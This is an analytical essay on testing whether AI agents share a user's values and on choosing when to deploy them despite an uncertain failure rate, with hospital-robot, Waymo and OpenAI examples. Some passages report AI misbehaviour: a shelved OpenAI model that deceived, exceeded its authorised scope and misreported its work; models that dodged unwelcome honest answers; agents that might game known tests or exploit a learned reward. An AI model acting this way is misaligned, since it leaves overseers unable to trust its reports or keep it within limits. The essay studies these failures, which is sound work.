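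Assuming the agent is rational doesn't fully solve this problem. A correct action shows only that the agent considers it at least as good as the alternatives, so the robot with zero weights might also have chosen it.

### Choosing which situations to ask about

Although action questions can't give certainty, some reveal far more than others. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, and the cell next to it is grey. From the top right corner, an agent can reach the goal in two moves through the grey cell or in four moves through white ones. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the longer way is better when

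$$(1+0.9^2+0.9^3)\,w_{\text{white}}>w_{\text{grey}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2.539\,w_{\text{white}}>w_{\text{grey}} .$$

Both weights are negative here, so the penalty for entering the grey cell must be more than 2.539 times the penalty for entering a white one. An observer can learn this by watching an agent that starts in the top right corner. In the other example, the agent starts elsewhere, and its path shows only that grey is no better than white.

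Brown and Niekum use this idea to choose demonstrations for teaching an agent. Each demonstration enforces some of the constraints, and the aim is to enforce them all with as few demonstrations as possible. This is a set-cover problem. Their algorithm, SCOT, repeatedly picks the demonstration that enforces the most constraints not yet covered. By a standard result, the demonstrations it picks cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best set of the same size. Finding the smallest set that covers every constraint can be very hard. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that a closely related problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

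The table compares SCOT with an older method that picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the remaining region. The results are averages over 20 random grids, each with 81 cells and eight features.

| Method | Actions demonstrated | Wrong actions afterwards | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the volume | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | almost none |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 s |
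| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 s |

Removing redundant constraints cut the number of demonstrated actions by about three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy. The older method stopped too early. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the remaining region of weights becomes a flat slice with no volume. The method stops at zero volume, as if nothing were left to learn, even if the slice still contains many wrong weights.

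Brown and colleagues turn SCOT's demonstrations into a test by hiding the actions and asking the agent what it would do at each step. They compare this test with two others that choose situations in simpler ways. One uses only the situations that produce the non-redundant constraints. The other uses critical states, where the best action is worth much more than the average one (the section on how people decide covers showing such states to users). An exactly aligned agent passes all three tests because it always chooses a best action, but some misaligned agents pass too.

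In one example, an agent on an island earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each land cell and 50 for each water cell. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational agent that uses these three features. The first checks whether the agent prefers reaching the goal to continuing across land, and the second whether it prefers crossing land to crossing water. Among the action tests, the constraint-based test covered two cells. SCOT covered a whole path starting near the water, including some cells that added no information, and the critical-state test included many redundant questions.

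They then tried the tests on many random grids, using agents with randomly drawn reward functions. The preference test made no mistakes. SCOT occasionally passed a misaligned agent, and the constraint-based test needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents. The critical-state test grew longer as the grids got bigger, even when the number of features stayed the same. That would be a serious drawback in a hospital, where thousands of corridor positions may all involve the same trade-off between moving quickly and not disturbing patients.

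### Building the test from a person's preferences

The nurse can't write down her reward function, so nobody can calculate the constraints from it. Brown and colleagues build the test from her preferences instead. A program asks her to compare pairs of routes and estimates her weights from the answers. The test consists of some of these questions, and the robot passes if it gives the same answers she did.

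The program selects the questions by first removing duplicates. It then removes those where the two routes differ by less than $\epsilon$ according to her estimated weights, because an acceptable robot could get these wrong. Finally, it removes redundant questions. A robot that passes may still not be $\epsilon$-aligned, because the weights are only estimates and several mistakes that each add less than $\epsilon$ of regret could bring its total regret above $\epsilon$.

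In a driving simulator, with a program playing the part of the user, the best tests classified every agent correctly. One of these tests needed only six of the 100 questions that the simulated user had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

The six-question test is a favourable example from about 2,000 tests (51 values of $\epsilon$, four different numbers of answers and ten repetitions). The experiment counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with the simulated user on every suitable question from a pool of over 1,000. The six questions therefore predicted the answers to a much longer questionnaire, which is impressive, but the experiment did not check how the cars drove.

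The pilot study with real preferences did worse. Its best test was 72% accurate on a set of agents chosen so that about half were acceptable, meaning guessing would score about 50%. The researchers used their own preferences, and counted an agent as acceptable if one route that was best under its reward function seemed reasonable to them. They call this procedure "unjustified" because an agent that drives well on one route may behave badly in situations that route never reaches. The pilot gives some hope that the method can work with people, but no usable estimate of how often the method would fail.

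Tests built from preferences can also be too strict. A question may compare two bad routes, such as one that hits a bed and one that hits a wall. A robot that would never take either route doesn't need to rank them as the nurse does. When Brown and colleagues generated larger tests with many such comparisons, almost no agents passed.

### The two-query theorem

Each of these tests applies to a single environment. A hospital would prefer a test that remains valid when it opens a new wing. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can be enough to test an agent across environments, even if the reward function is not a weighted sum of known features. For this test, the tester has to know the user's reward for every situation and be able to build artificial environments.

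The first step is to rescale the rewards so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose the worst is leaving medicine with the wrong patient, the best is a prompt delivery, and a late delivery scores 0.8. In the artificial environments, the robot can always either stay in its current situation or take a gamble that leads to the best situation with probability $\alpha$ and to the worst otherwise. A robot with the right goals should accept a late delivery if the gamble has a 79% chance of success, and take the gamble if the chance is 81%. If it does both, its own score for a late delivery must lie between 0.79 and 0.81.

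The first environment offers a gamble like this in every situation, with $\alpha$ set slightly too low, so the robot should always stay. In the second, $\alpha$ is slightly too high, so it should always gamble. A robot that passes both has rewards within a small margin of the user's everywhere. If that margin is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step, the robot's regret can't exceed $\epsilon$ in any environment with the same situations and rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, the margin of 0.01 in the example guarantees a regret of at most 0.2. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same guarantee needs a margin of 0.001.

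However, each query returns the robot's whole policy in an environment that the tester invented. For a robot that distinguishes 10,000 situations, the two queries contain almost 20,000 answers. The robot would also have to answer hypothetically or act in a simulator, because no one can build a corridor where turning left leads to a perfect delivery 79% of the time and to a medication error the rest of the time.

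The comparison with learning is at least fair, because it counts queries the same way for both. The test always needs two queries, while an earlier method by Amin and Singh, which learns an agent's whole reward function from similar environments, needs a number that grows with the logarithms of the number of situations and of the precision.

Failing this test doesn't prove that a robot is misaligned either. If a robot scores a late delivery at 0.815 and everything else correctly, it refuses the 81% gamble and fails the test. But its regret can't exceed 0.015/(1 − 0.9) = 0.15, which is within the limit of 0.2.

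### The premises and language-model agents

These proofs assume that the agent is rational, answers truthfully and describes situations in the same terms as the user. All but the proof of the two-query theorem also assume a linear reward function. An engineer could design a delivery robot to meet these conditions, but an agent built on a language model might meet none of them.

A rational agent can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no reward function would fit those preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for such cycles in 20 language models. They asked each model to choose between two tasks and then made it start on the one it chose. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, so the assumption that agents are rational may become more realistic over time. But several models also strongly tended to pick an option because of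 its position in the list. A tester can partly control for this by asking each question in both orders and counting inconsistent answers as failures. If an agent's preferences still contain cycles, right answers to six questions don't guarantee a right answer to a seventh.

A short test also relies on the agent's answers matching its behaviour. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared models' stated trust in people and algorithms with their choices of which to rely on. All but two models showed opposite biases in their statements and their choices. The median model favoured the human 2.6 times as often when stating its trust as when making a choice. The two exceptions, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old, so newer models may behave differently.

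The size of this gap depends heavily on how the tester asks the question. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared the rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, the correlation often fell to zero or below, because many then rarely expressed a preference. Forcing a choice can therefore make an indifferent agent appear to have the right goals. Since the proofs require strict preferences, a tester should offer "no preference" as an answer and count it as wrong.

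False answers from the user are a problem too. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) also uses each preference to narrow down a region of possible reward functions, and the true one is guaranteed to stay inside only if every answer is true. If the nurse misreads one question, the hospital could end up with a test that her ideal robot would fail.

An agent might also give right answers only because it recognises the test, and Santos-Grueiro argues that its behaviour outside the test could then be quite different. A short test makes this worse, because a vendor who knows the six questions could train an agent to answer them without changing anything else about it. The hospital could keep the questions secret or draw new ones for each agent, but then it would lose the convenience of one fixed test.

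Brown and colleagues regard shared, linear features as their biggest assumption, but they argue that a feature can be as complicated as necessary and could even come from a neural network. For example, if the nurse minds the third startled patient more than the first, the hospital can add a feature for disturbing more than two people. Shi and Knox also defend linear rewards as easy to interpret, and point out that their geometric method makes sense only if the reward is linear.

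But the user and the agent have to agree on what the features mean. Wang and colleagues had their 20 models label questions by features such as how much harm an answer could do. The models' agreement was 0.57 overall and ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 on individual features, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two agents that give the same weight to "risk of harm" could still treat the same request differently because they judge its risk differently.

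The list of features could also omit something that matters to the agent. The models in that study strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, a preference that few buyers would think to test for. If a hospital used such an agent to report delivery errors, the agent could pass a test about speed and disturbance and still delay reporting bad news.

### Little direct follow-up

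Few researchers have tried to extend the driver's test. Karnan's 2024 dissertation on mobile robots, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, covers value alignment verification as background, but its own contributions are ways to train robots. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found a significant shortage of studies that test value alignment with both people and agents. It also argues that assessment has to continue over time because agents adapt, and a single driver's test doesn't allow for this.

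*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest work on language models. Its method compares a model's outputs before and after training and infers a range of reward functions that could explain the difference. These functions are linear in features taken from the model's internal representation of the text. In the main experiment, the researchers knew the reward function that had been used to make the models less toxic. When they retrained the original model with the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as with the true one, but only after at least two rounds of data. With one round, the model learned to exploit errors in the inferred reward and produced broken text.

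The method did less well on helpfulness, which is harder to define. The inferred reward picked out the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and moving from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion barely helped. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is too simple for complex behaviour and that poor features can hide a model's objective. Their method also needs many outputs and a copy of the model from before the training, so a hospital couldn't use it on an agent bought without that earlier copy.

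Most current testing uses large collections of questions and scenarios rather than short tests. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes a common approach that combines question sets based on a particular framework of values with simulated scenarios that show how agents behave in context. For *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 4,335 tasks in 394 environments, with each task forcing an agent to choose between conflicting values. They conclude that the software around a model is becoming a more important way to steer an agent's values than training or prompting the model. A buyer should therefore test the complete agent, since the same model could pass in one product and fail in another.

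A large benchmark doesn't require a rational agent or a linear reward function, and its size makes it harder to pass by luck. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the agent will act as the user wants in situations outside the benchmark, whereas correct answers to Brown and colleagues' two questions prove that it will act as the user wants on the island.

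## Deciding whether to deploy when the failure rate is uncertain

Each of the earlier methods gives a hospital either an estimate of its robot's failure rate or a bound on it. To decide whether to use the robot, the hospital also needs to know what failure rate it can accept. That depends on how valuable a successful delivery is, how bad a failure is, and what would happen without the robot.

### The break-even failure rate

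Suppose a success leaves the hospital better off by $g$ than the alternative would, and a failure leaves it worse off by $l$. If the robot fails with probability $p$, the average gain per delivery is

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,l=g-(g+l)\,p,$$

which is positive when

$$p<\frac{g}{g+l}.$$

The alternative to the robot is a nurse who carries the medicine by hand. Suppose each trip takes $5 of her time, and a failed delivery costs $500 on average, including the search, the replacement dose and the effects of the delay. If the nurse never fails, the hospital gains $5 from each successful robot delivery and loses $495 from each failure, since it still saves the $5 of her time. The robot breaks even at a failure rate of 5/(5 + 495) = 1%, which is the requirement in many of the earlier examples.

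Nurses sometimes fail too. If 0.5% of their deliveries fail, at the same cost per failure, $g$ rises to $7.50, $l$ falls to $492.50, and the break-even rate rises to 1.5%. In general, if a failure costs the same whoever causes it, the break-even rate is the nurse's failure rate plus the saving per trip divided by the cost of a failure. By this calculation, a robot can be worth using even if it fails somewhat more often than a nurse.

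More serious errors need a stricter limit. If leaving medicine with the wrong patient costs $50,000 on average, and nurses never do it, the break-even rate for that error is 1 in 10,000. The limit of one in a million that the hospital considered earlier would match the break-even rate only if the average error cost $5 million. The hospital also can't allow the full break-even rate for both kinds of failure, because the same $5 saving has to cover both. If late and lost deliveries already cost $2.50 per trip, the limit for wrong-patient errors falls to 1 in 20,000.

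At 200 deliveries a day, or 73,000 a year, even small rates produce many failures. This table uses the 1% threshold.

| Failure rate | Expected failures a year | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73 | $328,500 gained |
| 1% | 730 | break-even |
| 2% | 1,460 | $365,000 lost |

The robot in the first row is clearly worth having, but staff will see it fail about every five days. An error with a one-in-a-million rate has a 7% chance of happening in this hospital in a given year, while a vendor with the same robot in 1,000 such hospitals should expect 73 of these errors a year. The break-even rate is the same for the hospital and the vendor as long as the total loss is the sum of the losses from each failure. That may not hold for the vendor, since one widely reported death could end the business.

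### Average estimate or upper bound

The hospital never knows $p$ exactly, so it has to choose which figure to compare with the threshold. Expected-value reasoning uses the average of what the hospital believes about $p$. The average gain is a straight-line function of $p$, so its expected value is

$$g-(g+l)\,\mathbb{E}[p],$$

and it makes no difference how widely the belief spreads around that average. A cautious rule uses the 95% upper bound instead.

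With the uniform prior from an earlier section, the average estimate after $n$ clean deliveries is $1/(n+2)$. It drops below 1% after 99 clean deliveries, while the upper bound takes 299. Between those two counts, the two rules lead to opposite decisions. After 150 clean deliveries, for example, the average estimate is 0.66% and the upper bound is 1.98%. A hospital that goes by the average would use the robot and expect to gain $1.71 per delivery, or about $125,000 a year, while one that goes by the upper bound would continue to have nurses carry the boxes.

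The best argument for using the average is that the threshold already includes the harm. The hospital put the full $500 into the calculation, so if it also uses a pessimistic failure rate, it counts the same harm twice. The 95% level is also a convention, unrelated to the hospital's costs. Approving an agent only when it is 95% likely to meet the requirement, as Jiang and Yang do for landing software, is right if a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, but too strict if the two are about equally bad.

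Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, add that a bound does not account for the chance that the system has no dangerous fault. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the robot can never confuse two patients, and thinks that otherwise it does so once in 1,000 deliveries. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but the average is 1 in 10,000. They call predicting future accidents from the bound alone "needlessly pessimistic".

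However, the average, unlike the upper bound, depends on a prior that someone has to choose. With another standard prior, $\text{Beta}(0.5, 0.5)$, the average falls below 1% after 50 clean deliveries instead of 99.

The spread of possible failure rates also matters when the harm from several failures isn't just the sum of the harm from each. Suppose two robots both have an average estimated failure rate of 1%. The first is known to fail on 1% of deliveries, while the second has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing on a tenth of its deliveries. Over 100 deliveries, each robot would fail once on average, but the second has a 5.5% chance of failing ten or more times and the first has almost none. A ward that can cope with one failure but not ten should prefer the first robot.

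The case for caution is weaker if the hospital can withdraw a robot after a few failures, because a bad robot won't stay long enough to do much damage. But withdrawal can't help a patient who has already died from the wrong drug, so caution makes more sense when failures could cause irreversible harm than when they only make trays late.

The hospital keeps the savings from the robot, but patients suffer its errors, and most of them never agreed to that trade. If the hospital combines savings and harm in a single total, large enough savings could justify almost any harm to patients. It can avoid this by ignoring savings when it judges patient safety, and requiring strong evidence that the robot harms patients no more often than nurses do. Bishop and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a public authority, which may want high confidence that no accident will happen, and a company that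 pays for each accident and so cares how many there are.

Another reason for caution is that vendors can choose which evidence to show. A robot that fails on 2% of deliveries has a 14% chance of completing 99 in a row and a 0.2% chance of completing 299. If the vendor runs ten such tests and reports only the best, those chances rise to 77% and 2.4%. Requiring 299 consecutive successes makes cheating much harder, though a vendor who runs enough tests could still pass. The remedy is to require every trial to be registered before it starts.

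It seems better to use the upper bound when a failure could seriously harm people who had no say in the decision, or whenever the vendor selected the evidence. The average is probably good enough for failures that the hospital pays for itself and can put right.

### When another trial is worth running

More trials are worth their cost only if some result would change the decision. If $V$ is the expected gain from using the robot, and refusing it gains nothing, the value of a test is

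$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_{\text{after}},0)\big]-\max(V_{\text{now}},0).$$

A hospital that goes by the average estimate of the failure rate and has seen 50 clean deliveries would refuse the robot, because that average is 1/52, or 1.9%. One more success would lower it only slightly, to 1/53, and a failure would raise it to 3.8%. The hospital would refuse either way, so a single further trial has no value.

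A batch of 100 trials could change the hospital's decision. The chance that all 100 succeed is 51/151, or 34%. The average failure rate would then be 0.66%, and the hospital would use the robot and expect to gain about $125,000 over the following year. If any trial fails, the average stays above 1% and the hospital refuses. The batch is therefore worth about 0.34 × $125,000, or $42,000. If each trial costs $20 for an attendant, the batch costs $2,000, or less if the hospital stops at the first failure.

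A small clinic with the same evidence but only 1,000 deliveries ahead of it should instead refuse the robot or wait for the hospital's results. Its possible gain is $1,710, so the batch is worth about $580, well below the $2,000 it might cost.

Testing one delivery at a time also loses its value once the record is good enough. After 198 clean deliveries, the average would stay just below 1% even if the next one failed. A run of failures could still change the hospital's decision, but staff can watch for one during ordinary work, provided someone records every failure. A hospital that uses the upper bound would keep testing for longer and could use the sequential rules described earlier to decide when to stop.

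### Restricting or supervising the agent

The robot from the first section fails on 1 delivery in 1,000 at night and 1 in 20 during visiting hours, and half of its deliveries fall in each period. Its overall failure rate of 2.55% is well above the threshold, but its rate at night is well below, so the hospital could use it only at night instead of rejecting it entirely. The hospital could also pay a remote supervisor $1 per delivery to watch the robot during visiting hours and step in before a failure does harm.

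| Choice | Yearly result |
|---|---|
| Robot works alone at all hours | $565,750 lost |
| Robot works alone at night, nurses carry by day | $164,250 gained |
| As above, but by day a supervisor watches the robot and catches 90% of failures | $219,000 gained |
| The same, but the supervisor catches 80% | $127,750 gained |
| Refuse the robot | 0 |

Supervision is better than the night-only plan if the supervisor catches more than 84% of failures. It is doubtful that anyone could sustain that rate while watching a robot that works 19 times out of 20. The next section covers how supervisors perform. Restricting the robot to nights avoids this problem, but the hospital would need separate evidence of how the robot performs at night and a way to keep it off the wards during the day.

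Refusing the robot carries no loss in this table only because the calculation assumes that nurses never fail. If they do fail, refusing a better robot means accepting their errors.

### Staged release

Another option is to start with a small deployment and expand it while nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping, and they worked out how fast deployment of driverless vehicles can expand at a fixed level of accepted risk.

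Their model starts with a probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault, so that it would never cause an accident through its own design. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, described in an earlier section, so the assessor says nothing about how bad a faulty system might be. Let $x$ be the probability that a faulty system would have got through its past operation without an accident. If the future period is $k$ times as long as the past one, the probability of no accident in that period is

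$$\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x},$$

and the method takes the value of $x$ that makes this lowest. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one would probably survive the future as well. The worst case is somewhere in between.

Suppose the hospital is 92% sure that its robot can never confuse two patients, and the robot has made 1,000 deliveries without doing so. The hospital now plans five times as many deliveries ($k = 5$). In the worst case, a robot capable of the mistake would make it about once in 2,700 deliveries. Even if that is the error rate of a faulty robot, the hospital can be 95% confident that the next 5,000 deliveries will go without such an error. By the same reasoning, the hospital can justify using the robot for another 25 days after five days without the error, and for another 150 days after 30 days without it.

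The table shows how sure the assessor must be at the start. The second column applies when new vehicles join the fleet at a constant rate.

| Future operation, as a multiple of the past | The same in calendar time, growing fleet | Initial confidence needed for 90% | for 95% | for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 77% | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
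| 10 | 2.32 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, the initial confidence is almost the same as the final one, so the record adds next to nothing.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner than a fleet of fixed size. If the production rate is constant, total operation grows with the square of time, so the fleet can run for only $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times as long as it already has, rather than $k$ times. For $k=5$, a year of safe operation justifies about another year and a half instead of five years. The result is the same for any constant production rate.

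A fleet's record supports a shorter period of future operation when the fleet grows suddenly than when it grows gradually. In one example, five vehicles run for two years in a controlled setting such as a mine or a factory. That record would support another ten years if the fleet stays at five, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles join every month. If three join each month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months. A company could use such figures to decide when to open a second production line.

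For passenger cars on public roads, nobody can credibly claim a high chance of zero faults. Bishop and colleagues start instead from confidence in a very low accident rate, but this works only early on. With 80% confidence in at most one accident per 100 million km, and a required 90% chance of no accident, $k$ is 3, so one test car could become three after a month. In this example, the approximation holds for roughly the first million kilometres.

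The model also assumes that the vehicles and their surroundings stay the same, and a single accident destroys the confidence it produces. Bishop and colleagues think this loss of confidence is right early on, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 km would be a strong warning if the target is one in 100 million. It becomes a problem later, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents.

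Staged release also puts the greatest risk on whoever comes first. In the hospital's worst case, the risk per delivery is about 1 in 34,000 for the first patients and falls to about 1 in 290,000 after 6,000 deliveries without the error. Later patients are safer because earlier ones were exposed to a robot that nobody had yet seen at work. The total risk is limited because the chance that the robot ever makes the error is at most 8%, but the model doesn't include a way to distribute that risk fairly.

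The hospital could start with deliveries of bed linen, or of drugs that would do little harm if given to the wrong patient. That protects the first patients but provides less evidence about the deliveries that matter most. Trials of driverless cars can use volunteers as passengers, but they also put nearby pedestrians at risk who haven't volunteered.

Under the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. By themselves, 50,000 miles provide very little evidence of safety. Even if they include no injury crashes, the 95% upper bound is 60 such crashes per million miles, about 16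 times the human rate in the areas where Waymo drives. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case that manufacturers must also submit. It can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it.

### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

The DMV restricted Waymo in this way on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

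The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo, which had a good overall crash record, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the November incidents happened despite restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway service in May, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and resumed the service later in the year.

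The decision is easier to defend than it appears, because Waymo's crash record leaves out freeways and the new incidents were direct evidence that the repair hadn't worked. The three cars in one closure probably failed for the same reason and should perhaps count as one failure, but even one is informative when the company has just tried to remove the fault. Cars can also enter many work zones before one of them hits a worker. Bishop and colleagues note that safety researchers call warning signs like these entries leading indicators, and that it is hard to establish how they relate to actual accidents.

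That difficulty is the best argument against keeping Waymo's cars off freeways. To compare this risk with the threshold, the DMV would need to know how many closures the cars had passed correctly, how often human drivers enter closures, and how likely an entry is to injure someone. Public accounts of the order give none of these figures. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, keeping them off could lead to more injuries, since some passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

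The restriction was at least narrow. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo's service on ordinary streets continued and that it had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in the other states, though the order didn't require it.

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that, to have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has published no failure rate or number of trials that would count as sufficient. Demonstrating a rate of at most one wrong entry per 100 closures, for example, would take 299 separate closures without an error. Waymo could collect that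 evidence without exposing workers to an unsupervised car, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that she cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, with problems in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its own work. OpenAI has not publicly identified the tests, and the reports give no scores, numbers of trials or pass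 marks.

OpenAI's published rules don't supply a pass mark either. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 forbids releasing models with certain dangerous capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

By August 2026, OpenAI was already revising its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it described preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of risk for cyberattacks, and said it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, and paused some training while it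 set benchmarks for alignment.

OpenAI's lack of a public number is common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) finds no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Developers use their judgement to set an acceptable failure rate for each project.

The known evidence compares the new model with the previous one. This comparison can't by itself show whether the new model is safe enough, but it is a reasonable basis for this decision if users would otherwise have kept the previous model. In that case, the gain $g$ was only the improvement over the previous model, so the break-even failure rate is lower than it would be if they would otherwise have had no model.

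Deception also makes supervision and staged release less useful. Supervisors often rely on an agent's own account of what it did, and a staged release works only if someone notices the failures. If an agent misreports its work, its supervisors and developer will underestimate how often it fails. That could justify refusing to deploy a model whose failure rate would be tolerable if it reported honestly.

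Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. The objection matters more for approvals than for this refusal. OpenAI gave up a product launch, so outsiders have some reason to believe the test results were bad. When the company approves a model it wants to sell, outsiders have much less reason to trust the result unless they can see the tests and the pass mark.

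## How people decide when to rely on an agent

A hospital can approve a good robot and still lose most of its benefit if nurses give it the wrong deliveries. Appropriate reliance means using an agent wherever it does better than the alternative, and nowhere else. In principle, a hospital can identify those uses by comparing the robot's failure rate with the break-even rate from the previous section. But nurses decide for each delivery, usually without knowing either rate.

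*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A nurse may distrust a robot and use it anyway because the ward is short-staffed. The ratings people gave robots they had taught by demonstration measured their opinion of the robots and could not show when people would use them.

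The robot's overall failure rate does not show whether nurses rely on it appropriately either. Take the robot that fails on 1 delivery in 1,000 at night and 1 in 20 during visiting hours. With the costs from the previous section, it is the better choice at night and a nurse is the better choice during visiting hours. Suppose the nurses on one ward divide 100 deliveries like this:

| | Given to the robot | Carried by a nurse |
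|---|---|---|
| 50 at night (robot better) | 20 | 30 (too little reliance) |
| 50 in visiting hours (nurse better) | 35 (too much reliance) | 15 |

The nurses use the robot 55 times, close to the ideal 50, so a hospital that tracked only how often they use it would notice little wrong. But they choose correctly only 35 times. A robot delivery gains $4.50 on average at night and loses $20 during visiting hours, so these choices lose the hospital $610, while the best choices would have gained $225.

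*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss, relying too much or too little overall and failing to tell cases apart. If the nurses had used the robot 55 times but picked the best 55 deliveries, the hospital would have gained $125. So using the robot too often accounts for $100 of the $835 shortfall, and choosing the wrong deliveries accounts for the other $735.

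Experiments usually judge reliance by results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, people answer a question and then see an AI's answer. When the two answers differ, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that they don't switch to. This is easy to measure, but it counts a sensible choice as an error when it turns out badly. By the same standard, a nurse who sends the robot out at night has over-relied on it whenever that delivery fails.

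*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, which they could complete themselves in under five minutes, and use it more often than others predict.

### Being told how accurate an agent is

Telling people a program's accuracy can increase their trust in it even when the accuracy is poor. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people used a program's predictions to help them judge whether texts were deceptive. The researchers varied the accuracy they claimed for the program. People told it was right 50% of the time trusted it more than people given no figure, although 50% is no better than guessing. When the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency, the 50% figure had almost no effect.

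The increase in trust is not dependable. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports a later experiment on deceptive texts in which guidelines combined with a statement of accuracy did not significantly increase trust. Both experiments used simple classifiers, and people may react differently to an agent that talks or moves.

### Seeing an agent fail

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 American adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The price was random, and they paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

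| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People used the tool less after more failures, but they reacted weakly. Based on the observed success rates, bids should have fallen by 20 cents between the first row and the last, but they fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their wording could explain why all the bids were low, but not why four extra failures made so little difference.

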